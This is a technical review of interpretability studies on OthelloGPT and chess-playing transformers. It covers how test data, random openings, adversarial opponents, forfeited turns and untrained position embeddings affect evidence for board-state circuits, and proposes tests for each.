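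We can't tell from this which circuit either model uses. The championship model might have local rules only for common lines, or it might have a general flip rule that works from wrongly copied colours. A tester could help distinguish the two by checking whether the model's errors after a detour cluster on lines that are rare in championship games.

### A game file with most of one opening missing

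Comparisons between openings also depend on the test games. Cao and colleagues took theirs from Adam Karvonen's public file of 990,623 random games and found that one opening was underrepresented. Because the board is symmetrical, each of Black's four first moves should begin 25 per cent of random games, but E6 (in the Federation's notation) begins only 10.78 per cent of those in the file. The file lists games in lexicographic (dictionary) order, and a 45 MB size limit cut off the rest of the E6 games.

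The other three openings each make up about 29.7 per cent of the file, so nearly two thirds of the E6 games must be missing. The remaining E6 games are probably not a fair sample. White has three replies to E6, and each should follow in about a third of random games. If the games are sorted by their full list of moves, the surviving 36 per cent would include all the games with the first reply, a few with the second and none with the third.

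This could easily mislead someone who tests a model by opening. If the model did unusually well or badly on E6 games, the one reply that dominates them might be the reason. An average over the whole file would also give E6 too little weight. If a model's error rate were 1 per cent on E6 games and 0.1 per cent on all others, the average should be 0.33 per cent, but the file would give 0.20 per cent. Cao and colleagues add that results for individual squares may look lopsided for the same reason, even if the model treats the whole board alike.

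The problem with the file should have little effect on results that don't compare openings or squares. Every game in the file is legal, and when Cao and colleagues grouped the games by their first five moves, they found no sign that the next move was non-random in the larger groups. The C5 test isn't affected at all, because Li and colleagues generated their own games.

The order of the file could also cause a problem for anyone who reads only the first one or two per cent of it, as Cao and colleagues did. If the rows are still sorted, nearly all of those games would share their first three moves. Shuffling the whole file before dividing it into training and test games would have prevented this. Counting the openings in a sample will show whether anyone shuffled it.

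A tester can easily replace the missing games by rotating the board 180 degrees, which turns every game that begins with D3 into a legal game that begins with E6. The tester can then use the rotated games in place of the surviving E6 games and give all four openings equal weight.

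## What happens when legal chess games are steered into rare positions?

Researchers have used random openings, unusual prompts and specially designed opponents to steer chess models into positions that rarely or never occur in their training games. These experiments all tested whole models, some using a probe, and none tested a named board-state circuit.

### Twenty random moves

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained 8-layer and 16-layer transformers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. From the normal starting position, the 16-layer model scored 69.6 per cent against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win. When Karvonen began each game with 20 random moves, the model's score fell to 16.7 per cent.

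The model's task is to predict how a game continues, and a game that opens with 20 random moves looks like one between weak players. Karvonen suggests that the model may play legal but weak moves because they are accurate predictions, though it might instead have lost track of the pieces.

To test this, he trained a probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 Elo from those rated above 2050. It classified 90.5 per cent of players correctly in ordinary games and labelled 99.4 per cent of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. The result for random openings is weak evidence on its own, because the probe could output only two labels and had never been trained on such games.

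Changing the model's estimate of player skill gives better evidence. Karvonen averaged the residual stream over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the model's activations as it played.

| Model | Normal start | Normal start, skill direction added | Random opening | Random opening, skill direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
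| 16 layers | 69.6% | 72.3% | 16.7% | 43.2% |
| 8 layers | 49.6% | 54.8% | 15.7% | 31.3% |

Adding the direction recovered about half of the performance each model had lost after the random opening. It helped much less in games from the normal starting position, so it probably counteracted something specific to the random openings. In a blog post on the same experiments, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen writes that he can't tell what explains the other half. The models may generalise poorly to such games, or adding a direction may be too crude to bring out all of their ability.

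Random openings might also make results more even for any pair of players. That would pull scores towards 50 per cent, so it could not explain a score as low as 17 per cent. Karvonen also tested this directly and gave the result in a reply to a comment on an earlier post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*. Stockfish level 2 scored 81.2 per cent against level 0 both with no random moves and with 20.

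A fall in playing strength is therefore weak evidence about a board-state circuit. A model could represent every piece correctly and still lose because it imitates weak players. Karvonen kept the share of legal moves above 98 per cent when he added the skill direction, which suggests that the model had not completely lost track of the position. But the 16-layer model's usual share is 99.8 per cent, so it could still have made up to ten times as many illegal moves as usual. He did not report how accurately a probe could read the board after random openings, which would have been a more direct test.

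### Asking about the board instead of the best move

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, had already found a way to test board tracking with prompts. They trained transformers on up to 200,000 games in a notation that gives a piece's starting square and then its destination, such as "f1b5". A tester can therefore prompt the model with a game followed by "f1" and see where it would move the piece on that square.

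One experiment compared two sets of 1,000 prompts. Prompts in the first set named the piece the player actually moved next, while those in the second named a different piece that could legally have moved. The games before the prompts were ordinary, but the second set required moves that players seldom have a reason to make.

The model trained on 200,000 games chose a legal destination for 97.7 per cent of the pieces that players had moved and 91.9 per cent of the others. With 15,000 training games, the figures were 74.0 and 65.5 per cent.

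Other versions of the model were trained on games with a letter for the piece type before some of the moves. Testers can give these models a game followed by "N", for knight, and check whether the next prediction is the square of a knight that can move. The version with the most training data was right every time for the type of piece that the player moved next, and 99.6 per cent of the time for other types. It was less accurate at choosing legal destinations, where its accuracy fell from 97.0 to 93.1 per cent in the same comparison.

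An appendix to the preprint, *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), sorts the illegal destinations chosen by the model trained without piece letters:

| Error | Piece the player moved | Another piece |
|---|---|---|
| Move impossible for that type of piece | 1 | 4 |
| Another piece in the way | 10 | 26 |
| Own king left in check | 12 | 49 |

Part of the increase in the last row arises because the king was the subject of 32 per cent of the unusual prompts but only 13 per cent of the ordinary ones. King moves were also wrong more often in the unusual set. When the king was not already in check, 31 of 296 king moves led into check, compared with 4 of 101 in the ordinary set.

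To avoid such errors, a model needs to know where several other pieces stand and how they attack. These results show that a test limited to the moving piece would miss most of the errors, but they don't show whether the model misplaced one of the other pieces or failed to work out the attack from a correct board.

Toshniwal and colleagues also report that their models were robust to a change in the input. Including the piece letters in training improved predictions on games without them. This is a mild change, because the positions were no more unusual than before and most training moves had no letter either. When every training move had a letter, the models predicted games in ordinary notation so poorly that the results didn't fit on the graph.

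Walker and Lyons measured board tracking more directly, since their networks output the board rather than a move. They tested these networks on games of random legal moves, first at their natural length and then with lengths matched to human games. Random games tend to last longer, so matching the lengths helps separate the effect of strange positions from the effect of length.

### The first check a model ever meets

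A test can also withhold a whole type of position from training. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes chess models trained only on games in which neither king was ever in check. The researchers then tested the models on unseen games at the first check, which the player must deal with immediately.

A model might choose a legal reply by luck, for example because the move is common. To control for this, the researchers paired positions in which the same piece, on the same square, had the same two candidate moves. One move was legal only on the first board and the other only on the second, because the wrong move left the king attacked. A model that always preferred one of the moves would be right on only one board of each pair, and a model that chose at random would be right on both boards in a quarter of pairs.

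The four models, with 9.7 million to 163 million parameters, preferred the legal move on both boards in 57 to 72 per cent of pairs. This is evidence against sequence memory and against local rules that cover only situations from the training games. But the models could do this without a general understanding of check. Even in games without a check, kings avoid attacked squares and a piece that shields its king from attack has to stay in the way, and the models may have extended what they learned from those situations. They also failed on at least one board in 28 to 43 per cent of pairs, so whatever they learned was not reliable.

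This is a stricter test than withholding an Othello opening, because the training games contained no replies to check at all.

### Opponents that search for mistakes

Instead of choosing strange positions in advance, Balogh and Jelasity wrote programs that look for them during play. They wanted to know whether a model is sound, meaning that its chosen move is legal after every possible legal sequence of moves. If s is the sequence so far, W(s) is the set of legal continuations and m(s) is the model's choice, a sound model satisfies

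m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal s after which the game can continue.

One illegal choice is enough to show that a model is not sound. The definition doesn't require the model to identify every legal move, so a model that identified just one in each position would pass.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models, one for each combination of six sets of games and four training methods. Three sets contained random games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million), two contained human games (500,000 and 16 million), and one contained 8 million games by chess engines. Some models learned to predict the next token, as OthelloGPT does, while others learned to spread their probability evenly over all the legal options. The researchers trained both kinds with and without a board probe attached. When they attached a probe, they also used its errors to adjust the model.

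On ordinary test games, the models trained on the three largest sets made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time. Each model then played Black in 1,000 games, starting after ten moves taken from its own training data. White always made legal moves, chosen in one of five ways. The table shows how often two of the next-token models failed:

| Opponent | How it chooses White's move | Trained on 10 million random games: all failures | The same model: illegal moves only | Trained on 16 million human games: all failures |
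|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move oracle | Looks one move ahead for the position where the model gives most probability to an illegal reply | 97.2% | 44.5% | about 39% |
| Board-state oracle | Makes the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible | 54.1% | 13.4% | about 6% |
| Adversarial detours | Plays the legal move that the model considers least likely | 51.6% | 25.6% | about 7% |
| Random move | Plays any legal move | 67.3% | 9.3% | 10.7% |
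| Sequence-model move | Plays the legal move that the model considers most likely | 17.2% | 6.0% | 28.7% |

(The approximate figures come from subtracting the increases that they report for random openings.)

None of the 24 models was sound. This is not surprising, because even a small error rate per move adds up over a long game. The model trained on 10 million random games had an error rate of 0.14 per cent per move on ordinary games. Against random moves, its games lasted about 107 moves after the opening, and it made roughly half of them. At its ordinary error rate, we would expect an illegal move in about 7 per cent of these games, close to the 9.3 per cent in the table.

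This model made an illegal move in 44.5 per cent of its games against the illegal-move oracle. The games lasted only about 52 moves on average, so the model's usual error rate would have produced an illegal move in fewer than 4 per cent of them. The model is evidently much less reliable in some positions than it is on average, and looking one move ahead is often enough to find those positions.

The result also held for a second architecture. Balogh and Jelasity trained another 24 models with the more recent LLaMA design, and these failed even more often. Against the illegal-move oracle, the next-token model trained on 16 million human games failed in 65.9 per cent of games.

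### Illegal moves and imaginary endings

The headline failure rates count a model as failing if it makes an illegal move or predicts the end of the game before the game is over. Against the illegal-move oracle, the model trained on 10 million random games had a failure rate of 97.2 per cent. Wrong endings accounted for 50.2 percentage points of that, and illegal moves accounted for the rest.

If a model wrongly predicts that the game has ended, that is poor evidence that it represents the board incorrectly. Models trained on random games spread their probability over many possible moves, while the end of the game has a single token. Suppose a model assigns 20 per cent to the end and 8 per cent to each of ten pieces that could move. The end is then its top prediction, even though it assigns a total of 80 per cent to the game continuing.

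Models trained on human games may also predict an ending because people resign or agree to a draw. About 70 per cent of the 16 million human games stop before the rules require it. When the next-token model trained on these games played against its own preferred moves, it wrongly ended 21.2 per cent of games and made an illegal move in only 3.0 per cent. Many of those endings may be reasonable predictions that someone would resign.

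Against random moves, the model trained on 10 million random games has a total failure rate of 67.3 per cent, but illegal moves (9.3 per cent) and wrong endings (16.4 per cent) account for only 25.7 per cent. The gap is larger for models whose games last longer. It probably consists of failures after move 150, the longest game length in training, where many of these models suddenly break down. The figures for illegal moves are therefore lower bounds on the total, but may be a fair measure within the training length.

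Balogh and Jelasity count an illegal move as a clear error about the board only if the model tries to move from an empty square or move one of the opponent's pieces. More often, the models chose a piece that couldn't legally move, or made a mistake such as jumping over a piece or moving the king next to the other king. Models trained on random games struggled most with king moves, much as in the tests by Toshniwal and colleagues, while next-token models trained on large sets of human or engine games struggled most with pawns.

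### Why human games can make a model look sound

By the headline rates, the next-token model trained on 16 million human games is much safer than the one trained on 10 million random games. This seems to contradict the Othello results, where random play produced the more reliable model. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the human-trained model looked good because it steered games back to familiar positions. Training on human games concentrates its probability on a few sensible moves, and it makes half of the moves in each test game.

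They therefore replaced the ten opening moves from real games with 20, 40 or 60 random ones. The table shows how often two models trained on the same 16 million human games then failed, one trained only to predict the next token and the other trained jointly with a board probe:

| Random opening moves | Illegal-move oracle: next-token model | Illegal-move oracle: joint model | Random opponent: next-token model | Random opponent: joint model |
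|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66.7% | 65.9% | 24.4% | 22.1% |
| 40 | 78.5% | 73.5% | 36.0% | 27.2% |
| 60 | 86.4% | 79.7% | 49.5% | 34.3% |

The illegal-move oracle's success against the next-token model rose from about 39 per cent to 86.4 per cent. If all of the model's failures were illegal moves, Karvonen's explanation for the loss of playing strength, that the model was imitating weak players, would not account for them. Weak players make bad moves, but every move in the training games was legal, so imitating weak players should not produce illegal ones.

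But the failures after random openings also include wrong endings, and no breakdown of these failures is available. After 60 random moves, one side may well be losing so badly that a human player would resign, so some of the increase could come from the model predicting resignations.

The openings also differ in length. The human games in the training set last 70 moves on average, so a game that begins with 60 random moves is already at a stage many training games never reach. A tester could isolate the effect of strange positions by comparing these results with games that begin with 20, 40 and 60 moves from real games, and counting only illegal moves. There is good evidence that the model does worse in unfamiliar positions, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

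### Does the model use the board that the probe reads?

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models, the board the probe finds has no causal role in predicting the next move. If this were true in general, a board-state circuit could fail on unfamiliar games without affecting the model's moves. But they probed only the last layer, which makes the conclusion much weaker.

Part of their evidence comes from gradients. For each position, they calculated which small change to the last layer's residual stream would most improve the next-token prediction, and which would most improve the probe's reading of the board. If the two tasks relied on the same information, these changes should point in similar directions. The changes were almost at right angles, with an average cosine distance between 0.966 and 1.000 (0 means the same direction and 1 a right angle).

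We would expect much the same result from a model that did use the board. By the last layer, the model only has to turn the residual stream into a score for each token, so the change that most improves the prediction is one that directly raises the right token's score and lowers the others. Any earlier layers that used the board to find legal moves have already run, so correcting the board at the last layer would not affect them.

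Karvonen's results suggest that a tester who examines only a chess model's last layer could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use its internal board at all. His board probes were most accurate at layer 6 of the 8-layer model and layer 12 of the 16-layer one, whereas his skill probes were most accurate at the last layer. When he erased a piece from the smaller model's internal board by editing a single layer, up to 85.5 per cent of its moves were legal on the edited board. Editing the last layer gave only 42.5 per cent, barely more than the 41 per cent without an edit.

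The board-state oracle made the probe less accurate, but it caused fewer failures overall than random moves did. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the probed board matters little. If we count only illegal moves, however, the oracle caused failures in more games than random moves did for 11 of the 12 models trained on random games. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, for example, it caused an illegal move in 13.4 per cent of games, compared with 9.3 per cent for random moves.

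This doesn't prove that misleading the probe caused the illegal moves, because the board-state oracle may lead to positions that are difficult in other ways. The oracle's low overall success rate isn't evidence against a causal role either, since so many of the failures under random play were not illegal moves.

Balogh and Jelasity give two conflicting descriptions of a 19 per cent figure for the illegal moves that this oracle provoked from the next-token model trained on 16 million human games. In the table caption, they describe it as the share of those moves that would have been legal on the probed board. In the main text, they describe it as the share that was illegal on the probed board too. If the main text is correct, the other 81 per cent would have been legal there, which would suggest that the model had acted on a mistaken board.

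The caption is probably right. The figure for the joint version of the same model is only 2.3 per cent, and its probe classified nearly every square correctly on ordinary games. A probe that accurate should identify most illegal moves as illegal, so 2.3 per cent makes sense only as the share it would have counted as legal.

Even under this interpretation, a low figure is weak evidence that the model ignores the board. If the probe recovers the true board, every illegal move is also illegal on the probed board. The model may have used a correct board badly, or an earlier layer may have used a wrong board that the last layer no longer contains.

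For models trained without a joint probe, the last layer is also a poor place to read the board. The last-layer probe for the next-token model trained on 16 million human games read 97.0 per cent of squares correctly, or about two wrong squares per board. On a stricter count that ignores correctly identified empty squares, it reached 91.8 per cent. Karvonen's probes, which read middle layers and used "mine" and "theirs" labels, reached 99.1 and 99.6 per cent over all squares. An opponent that exploits the last-layer probe's errors may not disturb the board representation that the model uses.

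The joint models, which were trained with a probe, provide some evidence that the board representation matters. On ordinary openings, joint training made little difference to how often models failed, and Balogh and Jelasity say that it doesn't help. After 60 random moves, however, the joint model failed less often against all five opponents. Against random moves, the difference was 15 percentage points, far more than chance variation over 1,000 games would explain. They trained only one model of each kind, so another pair might differ less, and something other than a better board representation could also explain the improvement. Still, a model that ignored the board would be unlikely to benefit from learning to represent it, especially in positions where memorised patterns are least useful.

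A fairer test would repeat the experiment with a probe on a middle layer. The opponent would choose moves that mislead this probe, and the tester would count only the model's illegal moves. If most of those moves were legal on the board decoded from the middle layer, the error would probably come from the components that track the pieces. If the decoded board was correct, the error would come from the later layers that use it to choose a move.

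## What happens late in a game and beyond the longest training game?

Othello and chess need different tests of game length. Testers can't give OthelloGPT a longer game than those it trained on, so they have to examine late positions and forfeited turns instead. A legal chess game, however, can run to hundreds of moves and be longer than any game in a model's training data.

### Legal moves before the full board

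If OthelloGPT computes the board before the legal moves, the board should be complete in an earlier layer. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues checked this on ordinary games. For each position, they found the first layer where their probes read all 64 squares correctly. They also applied the network's final linear map to each layer, as if it were the last, and found the first layer where the top-scoring squares were exactly the legal moves.

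From about move 30, the legal moves were sometimes correct in an earlier layer than the board was, and this happened more often as the game went on. In a growing share of late positions, the probes didn't decode a completely correct board from any layer.

Luck could explain some of this near the end of the game. With five empty squares, three of them legal, a network that tracked only which squares were empty would rank the three legal ones highest one time in ten. But after move 30, there are 30 empty squares. If ten are legal, the chance of ranking those ten highest is about one in 30 million, so luck can't explain why the effect starts in the middle of the game.

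Requiring all 64 squares to be right is also strict, since most legal moves depend on only a few discs. Nanda and colleagues therefore tried requiring only 90 per cent of the squares to be right, and then only the discs that make each legal move playable. Late in the game, the legal moves still often came before the board met these looser requirements.

Nanda and colleagues' explanation, the multiple-circuits hypothesis, is that OthelloGPT has more than one circuit for predicting legal moves. Late in the game, a simpler circuit might combine the information that a square is empty with a few facts about its surroundings, such as whether it is on the edge of the board. They did not identify the heads or neurons of such a circuit, so its existence remains an inference from the order in which the answers appear.

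The network still uses its representation of the board at this stage. In 1,000 positions after move 30, editing this representation left an average of 0.112 errors in the predicted moves, compared with 1.988 without the edit. This 94 per cent reduction is close to the 96 per cent for positions from the whole game. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the two circuits may run side by side, or that the network may compute a quick initial prediction in its early layers and refine it later using the board representation.

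But the edits changed the residual stream at every layer, so they would also have affected a simple circuit that uses a few discs near each empty square. A tester could instead change only the disc at the far end of a long line that makes a move legal. If a late-game circuit relies mainly on nearby discs, this edit should change the early-layer predictions less after move 30 than before it, for lines of the same length.

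Late in a game, the model's move predictions alone are a poor test of a board-state circuit, because the model could predict every legal move even if the circuit got several discs wrong.

### Neurons that follow the move number

A late-game circuit could also use the move number. Lin and colleagues call neurons that respond mainly to the move number "clock neurons", such as neuron 18 in the first MLP layer. They found evidence that these neurons respond to the position embeddings.

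Lin and colleagues suspect that clock neurons raise or lower the scores of squares that are more likely to be legal at a particular stage of the game. Corners and edges, for example, can't be legal in the first few moves but often are later. This would be a useful shortcut in Othello, because the number of discs on the board is always the move number plus four. They did not establish how the network uses these neurons.

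A tester could separate the effect of move number from that of the board by skipping two position embeddings in the middle of a game. Move 20 would get the embedding for move 22, move 21 would get the one for move 23, and so on. The moves and the board would stay the same, and skipping an even number of embeddings would keep each player's moves matched to the same odd or even positions. If the model then gave more probability to squares that are usually legal slightly later in the game, that would show it relies on move number.

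Shifting the whole game would be a worse test, because starting the game at another position might disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to the clock. Cao and colleagues found that the residual stream has a length of about 300 at the first move and about 23 at every other move, because attention heads attend to the first position by default.

### Do errors become more common late in the game?

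Cao and colleagues had OthelloGPT generate 1,000 games, and 11.5 per cent of them contained an illegal move by move 59 (95 per cent confidence interval 9.5 to 13.6). This tests the model's behaviour on games much like its training data, at least until the first illegal move.

The same paper gives two descriptions of a curve that rises to 7.1 per cent. The caption describes it as the probability that the model's next move is illegal, but the appendix describes it as the cumulative probability that at least one move up to that point is illegal.

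Under the caption's description, about 7 per cent of the model's moves near the end of the game would be illegal, whereas under the appendix's, the average over the whole game would be only about 0.13 per cent per move.

The appendix is probably right, because if the risk for a single move rose steadily to 7.1 per cent, nearly 90 per cent of the games would contain an illegal move, far more than 11.5 per cent. A cumulative probability rises even when every move is equally risky, so the curve is not evidence that OthelloGPT does worse in late positions.

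The cumulative curve should still end near 11.5 per cent but doesn't, possibly because it stops a few moves earlier, leaves out positions after a forfeit, and at each point averages only over games that are still legal, which removes the games where the model was most likely to fail. To find out whether late positions are harder, a tester could divide the number of first illegal moves at each move number by the number of games still legal at that point.

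### What should happen after a forfeited turn?

A forfeited turn is a better test of how a circuit determines who owns each disc, because OthelloGPT's input doesn't mark the pass. If Black plays move 41 and White has no legal reply, the input lists Black's next square as move 42.

Suppose a circuit infers the player from whether the move number is odd or even and otherwise applies a general flip rule. It would treat move 42 as White's. Since White had no legal move, a white disc on that square would bracket no black discs, so the circuit would place it without flipping anything. Black actually made the move and flipped at least one white disc. It is now White's turn, but the circuit would treat it as Black's. The table shows the result for each disc on the board.

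| Disc after move 42 | Correct label | Label from counting moves |
|---|---|---|
| The disc just played | Theirs | Theirs |
| White discs that the move flipped to black | Theirs | Theirs |
| All other black discs | Theirs | Mine |
| All other white discs | Mine | Theirs |

The new disc and the flipped discs get the right label only because two mistakes cancel out. All the remaining discs get the wrong label. A second forfeit, by either player, would make the move numbers match the players again, although some discs played or flipped in between might keep the wrong colour. This pattern is specific enough to test, and a general loss of accuracy would not produce it.

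Forfeits can test specific attention heads. Five of the heads that attend to only one player's moves are in the first layer. They receive only the squares played and their positions in the move list, so they cannot detect a forfeit and should keep alternating between odd and even moves. Maar's Previous Color Circuit has the same problem in later layers, because its attention patterns are nearly fixed. If the network gets the colours right after a forfeit, other components must be correcting what these heads copy.

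No published test has tracked these heads through a forfeit. Cao and colleagues skipped forfeits in their tests of illegal moves. The nearest result is Garg's finding that the model's top prediction was nearly always legal after a forfeit. That is hard to explain if the output depends on move numbers alone, because a circuit that computed White's legal moves after move 41 would produce none. But when few empty squares are left, many may be legal for Black, so a model could often be right by chance. A tester should compare the model's rate of legal predictions with the rate from choosing at random among the empty squares.

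No direct count exists of how often random games contain a forfeit, but the self-generated games, which closely resemble random play, give an upper limit. Cao and colleagues started with 56,000 positions and kept 54,766 after removing forfeits and everything that followed an illegal move. Forfeits therefore made up at most 2.2 per cent of positions, or about 1.2 per game. The true figure is lower, but the count leaves out the last few moves, when forfeits are probably most common.

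Forfeits could also affect the earlier finding about late boards. If the network correctly follows the real player after a forfeit, the odd-and-even labels that Nanda and colleagues used would mark every disc as wrong, and the network would seem never to find the correct board. Their probes were 99.6 per cent accurate overall, so this can have happened in fewer than 1 per cent of positions, but most of those would be late in the game. Repeating the comparison with labels from replayed games would show how much forfeits affect the finding.

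The forfeit test would compare positions at the same move number after no forfeits, one forfeit and two. At each layer, a probe trained with labels from replayed games would read the owner of each disc that the last move did not place or flip. If the circuit counts moves, the probe should give the wrong owner for those discs after one forfeit and mostly the right one after two. If later layers correct the mistake, the probe's readings after one forfeit should be wrong in the early layers and right in the later ones.

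A model whose input includes each pass, like those of Rofin and colleagues, would be a useful control. In *MetaOthello* (2026), Chawla, Hall and Lovato also define a family of Othello-like games whose 65 possible moves include a pass. Inserting a pass into OthelloGPT's input would not work as well, because the network has probably never learned what its pass token means. None of the games in Karvonen's public file uses that token.

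### Chess models after move 150

Balogh and Jelasity removed every game longer than 150 moves from their chess training data, counting each player's moves separately. When they tested the models against their five opponents, many suddenly became extremely unreliable after move 150. The effect was strongest in models trained on large datasets to predict all legal moves.

Balogh and Jelasity call this finding "alarming" and say it suggests that the models don't use an abstract board representation that is independent of game length. This test measured behaviour, so whether the result supports their conclusion depends on what caused the failures. The table gives their results against an opponent that moved at random. "Neither" is the total minus the two kinds of failure they list separately, and the last column excludes the ten opening moves.

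| Training games and target | All failures | Illegal move | Wrong end of game | Neither | Average length in moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random, all legal options | 97.5% | 76.2% | 9.2% | 12.1% | 80.6 |
| 10 million random, all legal options | 87.4% | 6.2% | 5.6% | 75.6% | 131.3 |
| 8 million engine, all legal options | 91.3% | 17.8% | 2.3% | 71.2% | 129.1 |
| 16 million human, all legal options | 91.4% | 15.1% | 1.6% | 74.7% | 131.7 |
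| 16 million human, next token only | 10.7% | 4.9% | 2.4% | 3.4% | 50.4 |

The fourth model failed in 91.4 per cent of games but made a recorded illegal move in only 15.1 per cent. Its games lasted about 142 moves on average, including the opening, so most must have come close to the limit. The failures with no recorded illegal move probably happened just after the limit.

Of the two models trained on human games, the one trained on all legal options failed almost nine times as often as the next-token model, but its games were also more than twice as long. Each model made about half the moves in its games, so the recorded illegal moves were roughly 0.25 per cent of the first model's moves and 0.20 per cent of the next-token model's. The two were therefore about equally reliable before the limit. The next-token model probably avoided the limit because it had learned to play well and quickly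 checkmated a random opponent.

Malformed moves may account for many of the unexplained failures. The models write a move as a starting square and a destination, with a third token for the new piece when a pawn is promoted. Balogh and Jelasity have a separate error category for output that breaks this format, such as "e8q", which has no destination. A model that can no longer format a move has a more basic problem than misplacing a piece, and its output is weak evidence about whether it still represents the board. But this explanation is uncertain because Balogh and Jelasity also report that attempts to move an immovable piece were among the most common errors for every model.

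### Untrained position embeddings

Position embeddings are a likely cause of the collapse. Balogh and Jelasity's main models use the GPT-2 design, which *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (2022) lists among those that learn a separate vector for each place in the input. Training never adjusts the vectors for places that no training game reaches, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out. In these chess models, a start token and 150 ordinary moves take up 301 places, and each promotion adds one, so the untrained vectors begin soon after the 301st place.

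The network adds these vectors to the tokens before the first layer, so all later computation depends on them. Even a model with a perfect board-state circuit could fail at move 151, because the circuit would receive an input unlike any it had processed in training. Balogh and Jelasity are right that such a model's representation of the board would depend on the length of the game. But the collapse doesn't show that the model had no representation of the board before move 150, or that it predicted moves without using one.

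Researchers already knew of this problem in language models. *Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via the Lens of Receptive Field Analysis* (2022) notes that position embeddings beyond the training length either don't exist or are new to the model. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) had shown that transformers could handle text longer than their training examples if only the position method was changed. Its method, ALiBi, replaces position embeddings with a penalty on each attention score, proportional to the distance between the two tokens.

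Balogh and Jelasity's additional LLaMA models provide some evidence from chess. Unlike the GPT-2 models, they could predict legal moves after move 150, especially when trained on all legal options. Balogh and Jelasity suspect the reason is the LLaMA models' rotary embeddings, which make attention depend on the distance between tokens instead of giving each place in the sequence its own learned vector.

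Yet the LLaMA models were still noticeably biased towards games of 150 moves. The one trained on human games and all legal options also failed against random moves almost as often as its GPT-2 counterpart (88.8 per cent of games, compared with 91.4), so position embeddings don't explain everything. The comparison can't isolate the effect of position embeddings, because LLaMA also differs from GPT-2 in other ways and most of its errors came before move 150.

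Another possible cause is that Balogh and Jelasity deleted games longer than 150 moves instead of cutting them short, so every training game that reached move 150 ended there. A next-token model would be right to predict the end of the game at that point, whatever was on the board. This can't explain much of the collapse in the fourth model in the table, which wrongly ended only 1.6 per cent of its games.

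### Separating length from the board

In chess, a tester can make a game longer without changing the position. For example, White can move a knight from g1 to f3, Black can move one from g8 to f6, and both can then move their knights back. After these four filler moves, the board is the same and it is White's turn again.

The tester could present the same position at moves 110, 142 and 158 by adding 32 and then 48 filler moves after move 110. If the model chooses legal moves at 110 and 142 but rarely does at 158, the board can't be the cause, because it is identical each time. If the model gradually loses track of the pieces as moves accumulate, its accuracy should already be lower at 142 than at 110.

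The filler should leave kings and rooks where they are, because moving them can remove the right to castle. It should not start when an en passant capture is available, because that right lasts for only one move. Repeating the knight moves would produce the same position three times, which can end the game in a draw, so the tester needs to vary which pieces move. A player may also claim a draw after 100 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move, so the filler has to stop before then.

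Filler can show that length causes the collapse, but it can't show whether the reason is untrained embeddings or the model having learned to end games at move 150. To separate these explanations, the tester could retrain the model either on long games cut at move 150 without an end-of-game token, or with each game starting at a random place in the list of embeddings so that later embeddings are also trained. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* cites a machine translation experiment in which shifting positions during training improved results on longer inputs.

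ALiBi would be a less suitable replacement for the embeddings in this test. A rook that last moved at move 20 is still on the same square at move 160, but ALiBi penalizes attention to distant moves, which makes it harder for the model to use the move that put the rook there. The model could then get the rook's position wrong because of ALiBi.

The most direct check of Balogh and Jelasity's conclusion would be to train a new probe on a middle layer of the original models, using positions after move 150, and test it on other games of that length. If the probe found the pieces as accurately as it does before the limit, including those that had moved several times, the models would still represent the board when their moves fail. If it did not, repeating the test on the retrained models could show whether they still represent the board once the embeddings have been trained.

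## What does the model do after an illegal move or on an impossible board?

The moves of a legal game determine where every piece stands, but the rules don't define a board after an illegal move. A tester can still work out what board each proposed algorithm would produce, then check which of those boards the model represents.

### Four possible responses to an illegal A4

Take the game C3, C4, E5, C2, B4, in the notation of the A4 rule, where letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. It is White's turn, and these are the occupied squares:

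| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | | | Black | |
| C | White | White | Black | |
| D | | Black | Black | |
| E | | Black | Black | Black |

White can't legally play A4 because the black discs below it, from B4 to E4, end at an empty square, and A4 touches no disc except B4. If the move appears in the list anyway, a network could respond in at least four ways. The last column counts the squares whose label ("mine", "theirs" or "empty") changes after the network processes the move.

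| Response to A4 | Discs that change | Legal next moves | Labels that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it and let White try again | None | A5, C5, F3, F5, F6 | 0 |
| Ignore it and pass the turn to Black | None | B1, B2, B3, C1, D2 | 9 |
| Place the disc without flips | A4 becomes white | B1, B2, B3, C1, D2 | 10 |
| Place the disc and flip anyway | A4, B4, C4 and D4 become white | B1, B2, B3, B5, C5, D5 | 7 |

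A general flip rule predicts the third response, because nothing brackets the column. The neuron L1N421 should push the network towards the fourth, at least in the second layer, since it responds only to whether B4 and C4 are occupied. None of the proposed circuits predicts that the network will ignore the move. The first-layer attention heads that signal which squares have been played do so for any square in the list, so the network should treat A4 as occupied even if the move was illegal.

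The predicted moves can show whether B4, C4 and D4 flipped. If they did, the network should predict B5 and D5 as legal moves, and if they didn't, it should predict C1 and D2. But when it is Black's turn, the legal moves are the same whether the network placed the disc or ignored it, so only a probe for A4 could distinguish those two responses.

The network might treat an illegal move as the opponent's if the opponent could legally have played it. Suppose White plays C1 instead of A4. Black could have played C1, flipping C2 and C3. OthelloGPT's input doesn't mark forfeited turns, so the network might treat C1 as Black's second move in a row. White had five legal moves and so couldn't have passed, but the network would have to compute that.

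### Can a probe recognise an illegal move?

Cao and colleagues tested whether OthelloGPT's residual stream contains information about illegal moves. In 97.8 per cent of positions, a player could commit any of their three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, failing to bracket, or making a move that only the opponent could have made.

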